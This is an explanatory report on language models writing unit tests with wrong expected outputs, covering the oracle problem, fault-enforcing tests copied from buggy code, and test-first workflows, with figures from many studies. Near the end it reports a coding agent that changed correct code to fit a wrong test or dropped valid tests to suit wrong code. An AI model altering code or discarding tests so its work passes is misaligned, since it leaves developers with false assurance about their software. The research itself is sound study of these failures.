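# Wrong expected outputs in unit tests written by language models

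## What a unit test asserts and two ways a model gets it wrong

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program, usually a single function, and checks the result. Programmers collect unit tests into suites and rerun them whenever the program changes. Large language models now write many of these tests, often for code that a language model also wrote. Such a test can compile, run and look sensible even though its expected output is wrong.

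*Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 papers, splits a unit test into a prefix and an oracle. The prefix is the statements that bring the code into a certain state, and the oracle is the assertion about what should then hold. In the review's Java example, the prefix builds a range of numbers that starts at 2, goes down in steps of 1 and stops before −2, and the oracle asserts that the resulting list equals 2, 1, 0, −1. For a simple function, the prefix is just a test input, the values the test passes in, and the oracle compares the result with an expected output.

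Model-written tests have four main uses. The first is reinforcement learning for code, where a model is rewarded when its program passes tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which uses hidden tests, and *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests from a trained model could supply the reward about as well as trusted ones. The second use is choosing among samples. Wang and colleagues had a model write 16 candidate programs and 16 tests for each problem, and kept the program that passed the most tests. The third is self-debugging, in which a model runs its program on its own tests and revises the program when a test fails. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examines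 this method. The fourth is regression testing in ordinary software projects, where the tests alert programmers when a later change alters behaviour that used to work.

All four uses depend on the expected output, which is also harder to get right than the input. Each of the four models that Chen and colleagues tried was better at producing valid test inputs than at predicting their outputs.

### The oracle problem

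The ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* defines an expected result (here, the expected output) as the behaviour predicted by "the specification, or another source". A specification is any description of what the code should do, such as a task statement, a requirement, or a docstring (the comment at the top of a function that explains its purpose). Relying on another source can cause problems because the most convenient one is the code itself.

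Running a program shows what it does, but not what it should do. Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong. The problem is much older than language models. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. By the time of their survey, researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but their many successes did not solve the problem of checking the outputs.

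*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a function that identifies leap years as its running example. Suppose the function receives 1900 and returns false. To judge that answer, the tester has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody has written down the right answers, and it takes a lot of effort to work them out by hand.

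Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by the source of their authority, meaning whatever one would cite to defend a verdict of pass or fail. An implementation-derived oracle is based on the current code, so it catches later changes but misses any bug that is already there. A specification-derived oracle is based on an outside description of the intended behaviour. Just over half of the 83 studies in their review use no specification to reach a verdict. Such verdicts are harder to defend when someone disputes them, but they aren't all bad. Mughal and Bilal note that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-checked program.

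Researchers usually settle disputes with a reference implementation, a program they take to be correct and use to judge tests and other programs. It substitutes for what Barr and colleagues call the ground truth, an oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has except in the most trivial cases. A reference implementation works well for a programming exercise with a clear task statement, but less well for commercial software. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, point out that two engineers may disagree about what the same code should do, in which case there is no single right answer for a reference to implement.

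### One function, two mistakes

Consider a function that should add two numbers:

```python
def find_sum(a, b):
    return a + b + 1
```

The extra 1 is a bug. Mathews and Nagappan (2024) gave this function to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*. Copilot wrote a test that asserts 4 for the inputs 1 and 2, 1 for 0 and 0, and 301 for 100 and 200. All three values match what the code returns, but none is the correct sum. A test based on the word "sum" would expect 0 for the inputs 0 and 0, so Copilot almost certainly took its values from the body of the function.

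Copying expected outputs from the code is a reasonable way to detect changes in its behavior. Testers call the result a regression oracle, which uses the current version as the standard for later ones. Most automatic test generators before language models worked this way because the method needs no specification. Harman and colleagues call its limitation the "Regression Only Trap": a test that must pass on the current code cannot catch a bug already in it. The copied test for `find_sum` passes with the extra 1 and will fail when somebody removes it.

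A model can also copy an expected value from the code without running anything. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles? (2024)* reports an experiment in which a model judged whether given assertions were correct. The model recognised fewer of the correct ones when it was shown buggy code. Asked to justify one rejection, it answered that the method was "expected to return -2", but it had taken that figure from the implementation, so "expected" described what the code does.

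If the model never sees the code and works only from the one-line specification "return the sum of a and b", it can't copy the bug, but it has to work out the expected output itself and can get it wrong. It may make an arithmetic mistake, such as dropping a carry in a long addition, or it may misread. In the Java example above, the range stops short of −2, and a model that overlooks this will expect a list ending in −2, making the test wrong even though the code is right.

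Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this approach on software with real bugs, giving models the business requirements without source code or worked examples. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with what the system actually did. This is the desired direction, but closer agreement does not mean the oracles were correct. To show what can go wrong, Wang and colleagues print three tests written from the description of a single programming problem. One has a wrong expected output, another has the right output for a case so simple that unfinished code would pass, and the remaining one is both correct and demanding.

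This assumes that the programmer wanted a sum. The function has no docstring, and its name is the only evidence of its purpose. A programmer who wanted a sum plus a fixed charge of 1 would consider Copilot's test correct. Whether an expected output is wrong depends on the function's specification, even if it is unwritten.

### Running each test twice

When a faulty program and a reference implementation are both available, we can sort tests by running each one on both programs. Each test can pass or fail on each program, which gives four classes. The class names follow *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026). For `find_sum`, the faulty program returns a + b + 1 and the reference returns a + b.

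| What the test asserts | Faulty code | Reference | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_sum(1, 2)` equals 3 | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `find_sum(1, 2)` equals 4 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `find_sum(1, 2)` is greater than 0 | passes | passes | weak |
| `find_sum(1, 2)` equals 5 | fails | fails | invalid |

The assertion of 4 is the copied one. The assertion of 5 stands for a slip by a model that worked from the specification. (A real model would hardly get 1 + 2 wrong, but the result is the same for a harder calculation.)

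With this bug, the two programs disagree on every pair of whole numbers, so no test that states an exact output can pass on both, and the weak test must use a looser oracle. Harman and colleagues give a more natural example, in which a new product should start with an empty list of suppliers and a test asserts `not locs`, where `locs` is that list. In Python this expression is true for both an empty list and `None`, so the test passes even if a faulty constructor leaves the field as `None`. The repair is to assert that the value is not `None` and that its length is zero.

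Most bugs affect only some inputs, so a test can miss a bug even when its expected output is exact and correct. For example, a leap-year function that checks only divisibility by 4 is right for 2024 but wrong for 1900. A test that expects true for 2024 passes on both the faulty code and the reference because it doesn't check the century rule.

The same function shows why a test's class is poor evidence of how the mistake arose. A model that misremembers the rule will expect true for 1900 even if it hasn't seen any code. The faulty function also returns true, so the test is fault-enforcing, just as it would be if the model had copied the value. When there are only two possible outputs and the code returns the wrong one, a wrong expectation must match it. Wang and colleagues list tasks with binary outputs among the cases in which wrong tests may start to favour wrong programs. The invalid class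 also has mixed causes, because a test with a correct expected output can fail on both programs if a library isn't installed.

Sorting tests in this way requires a reference implementation, which developers rarely have in practice. They see only whether each test passes on the current code. The assertion of 4 and the assertion "greater than 0" look alike because both pass. The bigger problem is that the assertions of 3 and 5 also look alike, since both fail, even though one reveals the bug and the other expects a wrong value.

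If the code is correct, the copied value is also correct. A mistake in working from the specification does harm whether or not the code is correct.

### False passes and false failures

The four classes describe tests, and two more terms describe what happens to a program. A false pass is when an incorrect program passes a test or a suite, and a false failure is when a correct program fails one. In the table, the weak test and the fault-enforcing test each give the faulty code a false pass, while the fault-enforcing test and the invalid test each give the reference a false failure. Only the fault-enforcing test does both, so it ranks the faulty code above the reference.

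Barr and colleagues formalise the same distinction. D(a) means that the oracle accepts a behaviour a, and G(a) means that the ground truth accepts it. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), which rules out false passes, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), which rules out false failures. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

A program normally has to pass every test in a suite, so one wrong expected output may be enough to fail a correct program. A faulty program passes only if every test misses its fault. Adding tests therefore tends to reduce false passes, but it also tends to increase false failures unless the added tests are correct.

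Many papers call one of these errors a "false positive", but not always the same one. Software testers treat a test as a detector of defects, so a positive result signals a defect. Harman and colleagues call a test a false positive when it fails but should have passed. The ASTQB glossary uses the term the same way and lists "false-fail result" as a synonym, with "false-pass result" as a synonym for "false negative". Researchers who generate code or train models on test results use a test suite to decide whether programs are correct, so a positive result means "correct". *CodeContests+ (2025)* treats test cases as a classifier of solutions and counts an incorrect solution deemed correct as a false positive, as do Chen and colleagues.

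The two meanings of "false positive" call for opposite remedies. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode (2022)* describes a dataset of programming problems whose false positive rate fell from 62% to 4% after its makers generated additional tests and filtered the problems. Those false positives were false passes, so adding tests was sensible. Harman and colleagues use the term for false failures, and want at most one for every four true positives because engineers who waste time on false alarms may abandon the tool. More tests of the same quality would only produce more false failures.

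A source's field doesn't always determine how it uses "false positive" and "false negative", either. Packt's programming guide *detecting false negatives and false positives* is about testing, yet it calls a failure on working code a false negative, as the reward papers do. The safest check is to find the sentence that identifies which program passed or failed.

Chen and colleagues use "oracle tests" to mean the trusted tests that come with a problem, as opposed to tests that the model wrote. In this report, "oracle" means the part of any test that decides pass or fail, whether or not that part is trustworthy. The terms "false pass" and "false failure" replace "false positive" and "false negative", whatever the original source called them.

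## Deciding whether the model sees the code

A prompt that asks a language model for tests can include the code under test. The code contains the names, argument types and constructors that a test needs in order to run, but it also contains any bug that the test should catch.

### How visible code biases an expected output

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. The method `StringUtils.equals` should compare the characters of two text objects regardless of type, so the string "abc" should equal a `StringBuilder` (Java's editable text type) containing "abc". The faulty version calls Java's built-in `String.equals`, which returns true only when both objects are strings. A model given this version wrote a test asserting that the two objects are not equal.

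The model probably reached "false" by choosing an input and tracing the code to `String.equals`, which returns false when the second object is not a string. This correctly predicts what the program returns, but not what it should return. The method's name suggests the other answer, but much less definitely. A program produces one exact output for each input, while a description leaves many cases open. For example, a short comment about comparing two texts may never mention objects of different types, in which case the code is the only part of the prompt that provides an answer.

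Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) explain in *On the risk of coding before testing* that a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and that each choice depends on everything already in the context. Faulty code in the context can therefore affect the assertion even if nobody asked the model to follow the code.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in the models' own probabilities, using the score

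S(T, C) = (1/|T|) · Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here T is a finished test of |T| tokens and C is the code in the prompt. The score is the average log-probability per token, so a value closer to zero means that the model is more likely to write that test. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 beside the buggy code and −1.31 beside the fixed code. Fault-revealing tests showed the opposite pattern, averaging −1.30 beside the buggy code and −1.23 beside the fixed code. Two other open models gave the same results in direction, and no model scored tests from its own developer. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 0.10 per token makes a 50-token fault-enforcing test about 150 times as probable beside the buggy code as beside the fixed code. The scores show that buggy code makes the matching test more likely, but they don't prove that models trace the code.

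Other clues in the prompt can counter the code's influence on the model. In one experiment from *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, GPT-4o-mini judged 62.5% of assertions correctly when the surrounding tests kept their original test and variable names. Its accuracy fell to 47.1% after the researchers replaced names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` and `path` with `test0` and `var0`. The original names describe part of the intended behaviour, so removing them leaves the model with less evidence to weigh against the implementation.

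### Correct code, incorrect code and no code

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared five prompts on eleven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and five open models of at most 22 billion parameters. The prompts contained the task description alone, the description with correct code, the description with incorrect code, correct code alone, or incorrect code alone. All of these models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

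The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three collections of Python programming exercises. Huang and colleagues kept the 470 problems for which at least one model had written an incorrect solution, and showed every model the same randomly chosen incorrect solution to each. The table gives plain averages over the three collections, in percent.

| Prompt | Output accuracy | Suite accuracy | Separate bugs detected | Shown bugs detected |
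|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4 | 48.4 | 40.6 | 69.0 |
| Description and correct code | 73.9 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 78.3 |
| Description and incorrect code | 47.1 | 27.4 | 38.1 | 63.3 |
| Correct code only | 62.3 | 34.1 | 35.5 | 64.1 |
| Incorrect code only | 47.0 | 27.5 | 23.3 | 42.1 |

Showing the model correct code raised output accuracy by 1.5 points, and showing it incorrect code lowered it by 25. If those averages held for a codebase, showing the code would improve output accuracy only if more than about 94% of the functions were correct. For bugs that affect few inputs, the loss would be smaller and the threshold lower. Even correct code did not improve suite accuracy over the description alone, although that comparison is rough because a longer suite has more chances to contain an error.

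More surprisingly, the description gave no protection. Models that saw incorrect code got 47% of the outputs right with the description and 47% without it. (Llama 3's figures are identical in the two conditions, which looks like a copying error, but the other ten models average out the same way.)

The two columns on bugs use different programs. The separate bugs are incorrect solutions that Huang and colleagues drew at random for this measurement, and the shown bugs are the ones in the incorrect-code prompts. The headline improvement of 24% is for the separate bugs, where detection rises from 38.1% with incorrect code to 47.4% with correct code. The figures of 75.0% and 87.4% quoted for HumanEval in the paper's introduction are for the shown bugs.

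Showing the model correct code improves bug detection more than showing it incorrect code reduces it, whereas the reverse is true for output accuracy. Someone looking for a bug doesn't have the correct code, so the realistic choice is between giving the model the description alone and giving it the description with the buggy code. Tests written from the description alone caught 69.0% of the shown bugs, compared with 63.3% when the model also saw the buggy code. This gap is much smaller than the one in output accuracy. One correct test on the right input is enough to detect a bug, even if many other tests in the suite have wrong expected outputs.

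Huang and colleagues also ran tests on the incorrect programs. Of the tests that models wrote from correct code alone, 26.3% passed on the incorrect program, compared with 34.8% of those written from incorrect code alone. Weak tests count toward both this pass rate and output accuracy, so subtracting the pass rate from output accuracy gives the share of fault-revealing tests minus the share of fault-enforcing tests. By this calculation, the difference was 36 percentage points with correct code and 12 with incorrect code.

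Models were misled less by code they had written themselves. On average, seeing incorrect rather than correct code lowered output accuracy by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere and by 8.5 points when it was the model's own. The drop varied widely, though. On HumanEval, GPT-4 lost 16 points with its own incorrect code and none with other models' code. The smaller average drop also doesn't make a model's own code safe to show. A model that misread the task when it wrote the code may misread it again when it writes the tests, whether the code it sees is correct or incorrect. In the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests that models wrote before the code detected 25% of faults, while tests they wrote after faulty code detected about 14%.

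There is little evidence from real software. Huang and colleagues tried 993 tasks from BugsInPy and SWE-bench, two collections of bugs from Python projects, but models wrote no correct tests for most of them, partly because the code was so long. The researchers kept the 41 tasks for which models wrote correct tests from either the buggy or the fixed code. Suites in which every test was correct detected 13.5% of the bugs when written from fixed code and 7.1% when written from buggy code. On 41 tasks, that is a difference of two or three bugs per model. Five of the eleven models showed no difference, and two accounted for most of the gap.

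### Judging assertions beside buggy code

In those experiments the model chose its own inputs, so a change in the prompt could alter the inputs as well as the outputs. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* avoids this by giving the model a finished test from one of 24 Java repositories and asking it to say in one word whether the assertion was correct. The researchers combined correct code and mutated code (the same code with a small inserted fault) with correct and wrong assertions, which gave four cases. They also varied the context, from the method alone to the whole class with its documentation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model saw the whole class.

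| Model | Correct assertion, correct code | Correct assertion, buggy code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3 | 37.2 | 62.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 46.6 | 66.3 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2 | 39.0 | 81.1 | 96.1 |
| Codestral | 80.6 | 72.0 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5 | 65.4 | not reported | not reported |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when it saw buggy code, and the researchers conclude that models judge an assertion by what the code does. The results for wrong assertions complicate this reading a little, because all four older models also rejected more of those when the code was buggy. The wrong assertions were failed attempts at an oracle for the correct code and had no particular link to the inserted fault, so most of them would probably fail on both versions of the code. Part of the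 drop in accepted correct assertions may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "incorrect" when something in the code looks wrong.

GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, was much better with correct code but lost more with buggy code. It dropped 19 points when it saw only the method and 27 when it saw the whole class. Warnings don't seem to solve the problem either. GPT-4o-mini still based most of its judgements on the implementation when the prompt said the code might be buggy, and also in a variant that asked it to summarise the method first.

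### Newer models and real bugs

Zhao and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test of showing models the code, using 318 Java methods with real bugs from the Defects4J collection. They tested eleven models, most of them from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4. In their data, 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed one, so they object to Huang and colleagues' practice of counting every pass on buggy code as a sign that the code misled the model. They counted only fault-enforcing tests, which they call "misguided".

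Every prompt included the method's signature, the class's fields and the constructors, but the information about behaviour varied between conditions. A "generated docstring" is a description that the same model wrote from the buggy code in an earlier step. In the audit variants, the model first looked for logical mistakes and missing checks in the code.

| Information about behaviour | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests | Methods with a fault-enforcing test | Methods with a fault-revealing test |
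|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 62 | 45 |
| Buggy code and generated docstring | 3.8% | 3.2% | 61 | 52 |
| Buggy code, with an audit | 3.9% | 3.1% | 66 | 54 |
| Generated docstring only | 2.7% | 4.5% | 48 | 73 |
| Generated docstring only, after an audit | 1.9% | 5.0% | 42 | 87 |
| None | 1.6% | 2.5% | 29 | 55 |
| Fixed code | 0.5% | 8.5% | not reported | not reported |

The percentages are low because most tests never reach the bug. The counts of methods are easier to interpret. An average model wrote a fault-revealing test for fewer methods when the prompt included the buggy code (45 of 318) than when it had no information about behaviour beyond names and types (55). But with only names and types, the model had to guess a lot, and 43% of those tests passed on neither version, compared with 19% of the tests written from the docstring alone.

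The table also confirms that adding information to the prompt helps little while the buggy code is still there. Adding the docstring left the share of fault-enforcing tests almost unchanged, and in the older experiments adding the description did not restore output accuracy. Auditing the code helped only when the code was then removed from the prompt.

Huang and colleagues saw no strong link between how well a model writes code and how easily incorrect code misleads it. But in newer data, the models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also wrote the most fault-enforcing tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because a model that writes more tests will have more of every kind, but the correlation between the shares of each kind is still 0.72. Reasoning models also wrote fault-enforcing tests more often than the others (4.6% against 2.9%). This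 fits the tracing explanation, because a model that follows code more accurately will also reproduce its bugs more accurately. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to make buggy code safe to show, although stronger models than those tested have since come out.

A model that sees buggy code does not always copy the bug into its expected outputs. When Mathews and Nagappan showed Copilot the buggy code, for example, most of the test suites it wrote revealed faults.

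### What an oracle needs from the class

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers took 36 recent bugs from open-source Java projects and, for each one, a test that exposes the bug. They removed the assertions and asked a model to write new ones. The model saw either the rest of the test alone, the test with the buggy method, or the test with the whole buggy class. An answer counted as a success if the completed test failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. They ran StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini with up to four prompt styles and five repetitions, for a total of 2,160 runs.

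The success rate was 40.7% with the test alone, 40.4% with the buggy method and 53.6% with the buggy class. The share of oracles that compiled rose from 49% to 59% to 76%. Dividing the success rate by that share gives the success rate among oracles that compiled, which was 83% with the test alone, 68% with the method and 70% with the class. The class seems to have helped mainly by showing the model which methods exist and how to call them. In one failed run, StarCoder called a missing method, `isSafe`.

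Including the class in a plain prompt also affected the two models differently. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 22% to 73%, and the oracles that compiled got better too. StarCoder's fell from 67% to 55%, even though more of its oracles compiled. With 36 bugs and two old models, these differences are only suggestive. Bodicoat and colleagues also supplied inputs known to expose the bug and never tested correct code, so their figures don't measure false failures in ordinary use. They didn't try a prompt with signatures alone, which would have separated the effect of the interface from that of the implementation.

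*LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), notes that source code can help a model resolve imports and construct objects, and can also supply expected outputs. It recommends recording these two uses separately. A test generator needs help with imports and objects in almost every real project, but taking expected outputs from the code is harmful whenever the code is wrong.

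### When showing the code is reasonable

The case for showing the model the code is clearest when somebody has good reason to trust that code. A programmer who is about to reorganise a mature module without changing what it does needs a regression oracle. Huang and colleagues also say that tests written from visible code suit mature software but are more likely to "bake in" errors when the code is immature. When the code is correct, extra context also helps a model write valid assertions. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, GPT-4o-mini's assertions passed 65% of the time when it saw only the method and 77% when it saw the whole class and its documentation.

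Even when the code is correct, though, showing it to the model may be less necessary than it seems. When Zhao and colleagues replaced fixed code with a generated docstring, the share of tests that failed on that correct code rose only from 37.5% to 39.0%, and line coverage went up slightly. The main drawback was one more call to the model. A programmer who is unsure whether the code is correct therefore loses little by hiding it from the model.

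Misplaced trust in the code does more harm. Charoosaei and colleagues inserted faults into 145 pull requests (proposed changes) from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, choosing faults that the existing tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote regression tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests were fault-enforcing, depending on the project, and only 2% to 5% were fault-revealing. After the researchers replayed the projects' later changes, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault. The model also had up to six turns to revise tests that failed on the faulty code, so seeing the code is not the only cause of these figures.

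A missing specification is the more common reason to show the code. Much software has no description beyond names and a few comments. Experiments on specifications sometimes hide this difficulty. For example, Ma wrote the business requirements by hand from the differences between the buggy and fixed versions, but someone looking for an unknown bug doesn't have the fixed version. When there is no specification, the generated docstring is a reasonable compromise, because the model reads the code once to infer its purpose and then writes the tests without seeing the code.

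The compromise has limits because, as Liang and colleagues point out, a docstring generated from buggy code still depends on that code, even if the test writer never sees it. Zhao and colleagues found that of the 318 docstrings Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after an audit, 48 still described the buggy behaviour and 198 described the corrected behaviour. Those 48 accounted for more than half of the methods with fault-enforcing tests. A docstring is much shorter than a test suite, so a person who knows what the method is for could read it before the model writes any tests. The audit can also introduce errors, because a model that looks for bugs will sometimes invent one. The share of tests that failed on both versions rose from about 16% to 18%.

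If the only problem is that tests won't compile, the model needs the interface but not the method body. Signatures, fields and constructors are usually enough for calling a method, although Zhao and colleagues warn that they may not be enough in large projects with many dependencies or complicated internal state. Another option is to generate the inputs and expected outputs in separate steps. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model writes complete tests and the researchers keep only the part that sets up and calls the code. The model then writes a new oracle for each test from the natural-language description, with the faulty implementation left out of the prompt. The code can still influence which inputs the tests use, but the expected outputs have to come from the description.

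## Writing the tests before or after the code

A language model that writes both a program and its tests can write the tests first and then write code that passes them, which programmers call test-driven development. It can also write the code first and the tests later in the same conversation, as happens when someone asks a coding assistant for a function and then for tests of it. Or it can write the tests in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the program's description but not its code.

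A model has no memory of other conversations, so the order matters only through what is in the context at the time.

| Arrangement | The tests can depend on | The code can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests first, then code | description | description and tests |
| Code first, tests in the same conversation | description and code | description |
| Code and tests in separate contexts | description | description |

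If the context contains only the description, whether the code already exists makes no difference to the tests. Writing the tests first is therefore as safe for the tests as writing them in a fresh context, and the two approaches differ only in how they affect the code. This assumes that the model can't access the code, but an agent working in a repository can open the source file even from a new conversation. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) evaluated three coding agents on 240 real projects, and the agents' reasoning traces suggest that they based expected outputs on the implementation.

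### Tests written after faulty code

In the most direct study of these workflows, Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of faults, while tests written after faulty code detected about 14%. They used three collections of Python exercises: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974 tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use many libraries). Five models wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept the programs that ran but gave a wrong output, and dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

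The models then wrote tests and were allowed to fix compilation errors but not failing assertions. A fault counted as detected if at least one test was fault-revealing. For the same-conversation workflow, the researchers inserted the chosen faulty program as the model's own earlier reply, so that all workflows were tested on the same faults.

They also tried putting the code in a fresh prompt, with and without the description. In addition, they tried three techniques that might make a model more careful. The first has the model summarise the code before writing tests. Chain-of-thought prompting has it reason about the expected behaviour first. Chain-of-verification has it write the tests, answer questions that check them, and revise them. The table shows how many percentage points of fault detection each condition lost compared with the description alone.

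| Model | Description and code, fresh prompt | Code earlier in the conversation | Summary | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
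| Average | 13.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

Two of these averages, calculated from the paper's per-model figures, are exactly one point higher than the published ones, which are 11.7 points for the conversation and 13.4 for chain-of-thought. The headline rates of 25% and 14% fit 11.7 slightly better than 12.7, so the mistake could also be in one of the per-model figures. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, because every difference in the table is statistically significant.

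Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the order of writing code and tests matters. But in their conversation workflow, the faulty code stays in the context while the model writes the tests, so the order and the visibility of the code change together. We can roughly separate the two effects using the first two columns of the table. The loss was 13.2 points when the code was pasted into a fresh prompt and 12.7 points when it appeared earlier in the conversation. The direction of this difference varies between models, and its size never exceeds 3 points. Visibility therefore seems to explain the whole loss, with no sign of an extra effect of order.

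The description hardly helped once the code was visible. Models that saw both detected only 1.9 points more faults than models that saw the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. In older experiments by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, adding the description to incorrect code raised detection of the code's bugs by about 21 points. None of the three prompting techniques recovered the loss on average. The result for summaries agrees with the Java experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which a generated docstring helped only when the buggy code was no longer in the prompt.

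### Other explanations for the gap

Konstantinou and colleagues checked whether tests written from the description detected more faults because there were more of them or because they ran more of the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage was between 95% and 99% in nearly every condition. The exception was code without a description, where it fell as low as 83% for GPT-5-mini. Lower coverage may explain part of the small difference between that condition and the one with both the code and the description, but it doesn't explain the main result.

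The researchers also measured how often tests triggered faults. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference give different outputs, whatever the test asserts. Tests written from the description often had the lowest triggering rate of any condition, even though they detected the most faults. Their assertions were therefore more likely to catch a fault once it was triggered.

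This suggests that the expected outputs are the cause, but the study did not check them directly. A test can trigger a fault without detecting it because it expects the faulty output, because it expects some other wrong value, or because its assertion is too loose. Only the first is an error copied from the code, and the study doesn't report how often each occurred. Zhao and colleagues did count fault-enforcing tests, and found that they are more common in Java when the model sees buggy code.

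Clear task descriptions might also explain much of the advantage of writing tests without the code. To test this, Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment on MBPP with three weakened versions of each description. One left out information, one used vaguer words, and one changed the syntax and formatting. Tests written from these versions still detected 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points more faults than tests written from the description and the code together. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original.

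That result is not a reason to write vague requirements. MBPP is a well-known collection of short exercises from 2021, and a model that has seen many similar exercises can often guess the task from a few words. A vague description of a company's refund rules would leave the model much more to guess.

### What the detection rate leaves out

The researchers deliberately chose bugs that few reference tests expose, so the absolute rates, including the 25%, are for difficult bugs and are hard to apply elsewhere. This choice may also have widened the gap. Huang and colleagues used randomly chosen incorrect programs and found that adding the buggy code to the description reduced detection by less than 6 points. When a bug affects only a few inputs, a suite has fewer chances to include a correct test that catches it, so a single expected output copied from the buggy code may be enough to miss it.

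Another limitation is that all five models are small, inexpensive or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may lose more or less than these did, though the Java experiments suggest that they are affected too.

For someone who has to use the tests, the most important limitation is that the metric doesn't penalise false failures. A suite with one fault-revealing test and nine tests with wrong expected outputs gets the same credit as a suite of ten correct tests that reveals the fault. A method could therefore improve its score by producing many speculative tests, some of them right, even if most correct programs would fail the suite. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four recent models write suites from specifications alone. The developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of those suites, depending on the model.

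The experiment gives good evidence that hiding faulty code helps a model find difficult bugs, but no evidence that failing a test written this way means a program is wrong. The researchers chose not to repair failing assertions, whereas many tools revise or discard any test that fails on the current code, which would remove the tests that detect its faults.

### Errors passed from tests to code

When a model writes the tests first, mistakes in the tests can carry over into the code. *MineValiCoder* (2026) gives the example of a function that should square a number. A generated test expects 6 for the input 4, and the model satisfies it by returning `x + 2`. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) describes a subtler case in a function that formats durations. The right output for one hour is "1h", but a wrong expected value in a test can push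 the code towards "1h 0m 0s".

Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests doesn't prevent wrong expected outputs. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, the model had no access to the code. When it was given only a short task description and an instruction to cover edge cases, its tests wrongly failed 33% of the correct programs. The rate fell to 0% when it was also given a detailed list of rules. Each false failure starts an unnecessary repair of correct code.

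Failures alone don't show which tests are wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests that a large Qwen model wrote over ten rounds of generating and revising code. On average, a test failed 37% of the programs, but most tests fell into two groups: those that most programs passed and those that most programs failed. The paper describes the second group as stringent tests, for example of edge cases. Some probably are, but a test with a wrong expected output would also fail most programs.

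*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often wrong tests spoil correct code. It evaluates an agent that writes tests, then code, and then revises both for up to ten rounds, using 455 functions from eight Python repositories. In less than 10% of its failures, the agent had either changed correct code to fit a wrong test or dropped valid tests to suit wrong code. In most failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the repository's, because the agent had either left the relevant behaviour out of its tests or misunderstood it in both the tests and the code.

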